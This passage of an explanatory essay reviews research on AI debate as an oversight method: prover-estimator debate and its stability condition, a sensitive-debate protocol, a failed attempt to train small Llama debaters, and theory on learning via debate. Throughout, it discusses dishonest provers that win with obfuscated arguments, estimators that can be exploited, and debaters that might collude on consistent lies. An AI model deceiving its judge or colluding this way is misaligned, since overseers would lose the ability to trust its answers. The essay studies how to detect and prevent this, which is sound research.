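Brown-Cohen and colleagues exclude this case with a condition called **ρ-stability**. If the answer to each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have a probability of at most ρ × ε of being wrong. An argument that needs all ten of its parts has a ρ of 10. Setting ρ to 10 in the protocol would make honesty the better choice again, and the estimator would lose 0.01 instead of 0.1, but the rewards would be very small.

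An argument that combines many independent pieces of evidence can be much more stable. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug support it, and the conclusion depends on the majority. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the conclusion, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are.

The condition therefore suits much of empirical science better than mathematical proof, where one wrong step can invalidate the argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest handling mathematical claims separately, with proofs that a computer can check. The debate training runs described earlier all used mathematics or reading comprehension, and the condition tends to exclude ordinary step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems.

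The main theorem shows that an honest prover can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), however powerful the estimator is, if the prover can answer every subclaim and its way of splitting the question is stable.

The other half of the theorem caps what a dishonest prover can earn. For every prover strategy, there is an estimator that limits the prover's average reward to about 1/ρ^(d+1) times its accuracy. A prover that is right on 80% of questions can earn only about 80% of the honest reward. This half doesn't require the argument to be stable, so a false argument loses even if it is unstable. But an unstable true argument can also lose, so the rules protect against false acceptances partly by allowing more false rejections.

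Together, these results imply that the prover answers nearly all questions correctly at a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the prover commits to a strategy and the other player then chooses its best reply. The estimator needs more computing power than the prover. The theoretical limit on how much more contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

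### A simpler game with a stronger guarantee

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a stronger result for the same kind of problem. The prover splits a claim into subclaims and says which are true. The critic then calculates whether the conclusion is too sensitive to errors. If it is, the prover loses immediately. If not, the critic picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

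Suppose the prover falsely claims that most of the published papers support a conclusion, and lists two thirds of them as supporting it. At least a quarter of the listed papers must then be false examples, so a critic who picks one at random finds a false example at least 25% of the time. If the debate has three levels like this, the critic catches the lie with probability at least (1/4)³, or 1 in 64. Running about 190 debates would give a 95% chance of catching it. With 99 papers or subclaims at each level, checking everything would mean looking at 970,299 items.

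If the prover says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the conclusion, a single error would overturn the majority. The critic can object that the claim is too sensitive to errors, and the prover loses even if it told the truth.

Honesty is each player's best strategy here whatever the other does, and this holds on every question, not just on average. The critic's role is also much harder to abuse, because the critic follows a set procedure and makes no speech. But Li and colleagues assume that everyone has agreed on how the subclaims determine the conclusion. In a messy real argument, people would often disagree about that, and a player could try to mislead the judge about it.

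Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better on these problems if its only access to human judgment is through questions, because the number of questions must grow in proportion to ρ^d. Better rules alone therefore won't make it possible to check highly sensitive arguments with only a few questions.

### The test by Guan and Hou

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models to play prover-estimator debate. Both players began as 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models with separate weights. The questions came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. The prover broke the claim that a given answer was correct into smaller claims, and the estimator gave probabilities. Larger commercial models supplied the correct verdicts by majority vote.

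Training ran for up to 100 iterations, with three debates for each question in a batch. The estimator learned at every iteration and the prover at every fifth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend this kind of schedule because the estimator should be close to its best reply whenever the prover changes.

Neither player learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its errors varied widely from one iteration to the next. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and it behaved almost the same as the original model. In a sample debate with a 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave nearly all of them a probability of about 50%. An 8-billion-parameter model did no better in 120 iterations, which took four days.

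Guan and Hou describe two baselines: a single model that answers directly, and an ordinary debate in which a challenger picks the subclaim to attack. But their reported results compare training only with a run in which neither player learned, so they don't show whether prover-estimator debate did worse than these baselines.

Guan and Hou conclude that the protocol's incentives don't match what gradient-based training can learn, and that the failure isn't only due to scale. That is a lot to infer from these runs. The theorem for honest provers assumes a prover that can break a question into sensible parts and answer them, and this prover couldn't. Their abstract also mentions strategies that exploit the estimator's weaknesses, but a prover that hardly changed can't have learned to exploit much. The experiment also included no deliberately obfuscated arguments. The model's small size and the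 difficulty of long passages are simpler explanations, and Guan and Hou list limited model size and computing among their limitations.

The small Llama debaters of Arnesen, Rein and Michael learned from questions in the same collection, so the task wasn't hopeless for small models. But quoting a passage to support an assigned answer is probably easier than inventing a chain of subclaims.

The estimator's training also departed from the protocol. In the theory, the estimator gains whatever the prover loses, and the judge rules on only one subclaim at the end. Guan and Hou instead trained the estimator on correct labels for the subclaims, with a penalty of (label − probability)². A probability of 50% always gets a penalty of 0.25, while 90% gets 0.01 if the subclaim is true and 0.81 if it is false. Training on labels should have made the estimator's job easier, so its failure is fairly good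 evidence that these models weren't capable of the task. But it also meant the estimator wasn't playing a zero-sum game, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the protocol's own rewards would keep the estimator honest.

The estimator could also give each subclaim a separate probability instead of a joint one. In the ten-part example, if it gives each part 90% and the draws are independent, all ten come out true about 35% of the time. The estimator then contradicts its own 0% for the whole claim, and the prover earns a reward for an obfuscated argument.

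### Does training find the equilibrium?

The proof shows that a good estimator exists but doesn't provide a way to train one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct the estimator with a form of gradient descent that corrects its probabilities wherever the prover could distinguish them from the truth. Each correction uses the true answers, which nobody has for the problems that debate is meant to solve. They say the procedure "cannot be run" and use it only to show that a small enough estimator exists.

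The rewards that separate honest from dishonest provers can also be tiny. With ρ at 4 and three splits, the honest reward is 1/256. If a prover's accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, the limit on its average reward rises by only about 0.0004, while the judge's final verdict can change the reward from a single debate by as much as 1. Detecting the difference may take a very large number of training debates, especially if the judge's errors add noise.

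Irving and colleagues had already warned that players could reach the equilibrium and then leave it. Once both players are honest, they no longer see lies and may forget how to expose them, so a dishonest player could win for a while. This resembles the GAN discriminators that forgot how to recognise old fakes. Irving and colleagues suggest a similar remedy, a pool of opponents from different stages of training, but they knew of no theory that guaranteed stable convergence.

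*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies players that must learn what the judge accepts. In one example, the same yes-or-no question comes up every round, and the proposer can use either of two arguments. The first makes the judge give the right answer whatever the critic says, while the second lets the critic decide the verdict. A proposer that chooses at random has a one-in-four chance of starting with the wrong answer and the second argument. If that happens and the critic always agrees with the proposer, the proposer wins every round and never has a reason to change.

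That critic is optimal if the aim is to minimise losses in the worst case, because a perfect proposer would beat any critic every time. Lechner and colleagues fix this by counting only the rounds that the critic could have won. The critic then does best by always disagreeing, and the proposer makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average. A critic trained in the usual way would probably learn to disagree anyway, since that wins more often. The example is therefore a better argument against defining good play by worst-case losses than against debate training in general.

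Their result about the judge's mistakes is more worrying. In ordinary online learning, the number of extra errors is roughly the number of wrong labels plus a smaller term. In debate, the learner never sees the right answer, only the judge's verdict on an argument. For some problems, the number of errors grows with the number of wrong verdicts multiplied by the number of errors the players would have made with a perfect judge. These are worst cases, but they occur even when neither player tries to exploit the judge.

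Lechner and colleagues also construct a problem on which opposing debaters can be wrong half the time, while cooperating ones make at most one mistake. They suggest that developers try cooperation, but their model assumes that cooperating players want to find the right answer. If developers could count on that, they would have much less need for debate. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both players for honesty but worried that the players would tell consistent lies together.

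A better test of prover-estimator debate would use capable models, the protocol's own rewards and questions with known answers, such as whether most of a set of documents support a claim. Researchers could use the answer key to build a reference estimator that always gives the right probabilities, then play the trained prover against both this and the trained estimator. If false claims earned more against the trained estimator than against the reference, training would have failed to find the estimator's best reply. If false claims also earned a reward against the reference, the judge would have to be making mistakes, because an estimator with the right answers has no other way to lose on a false claim.
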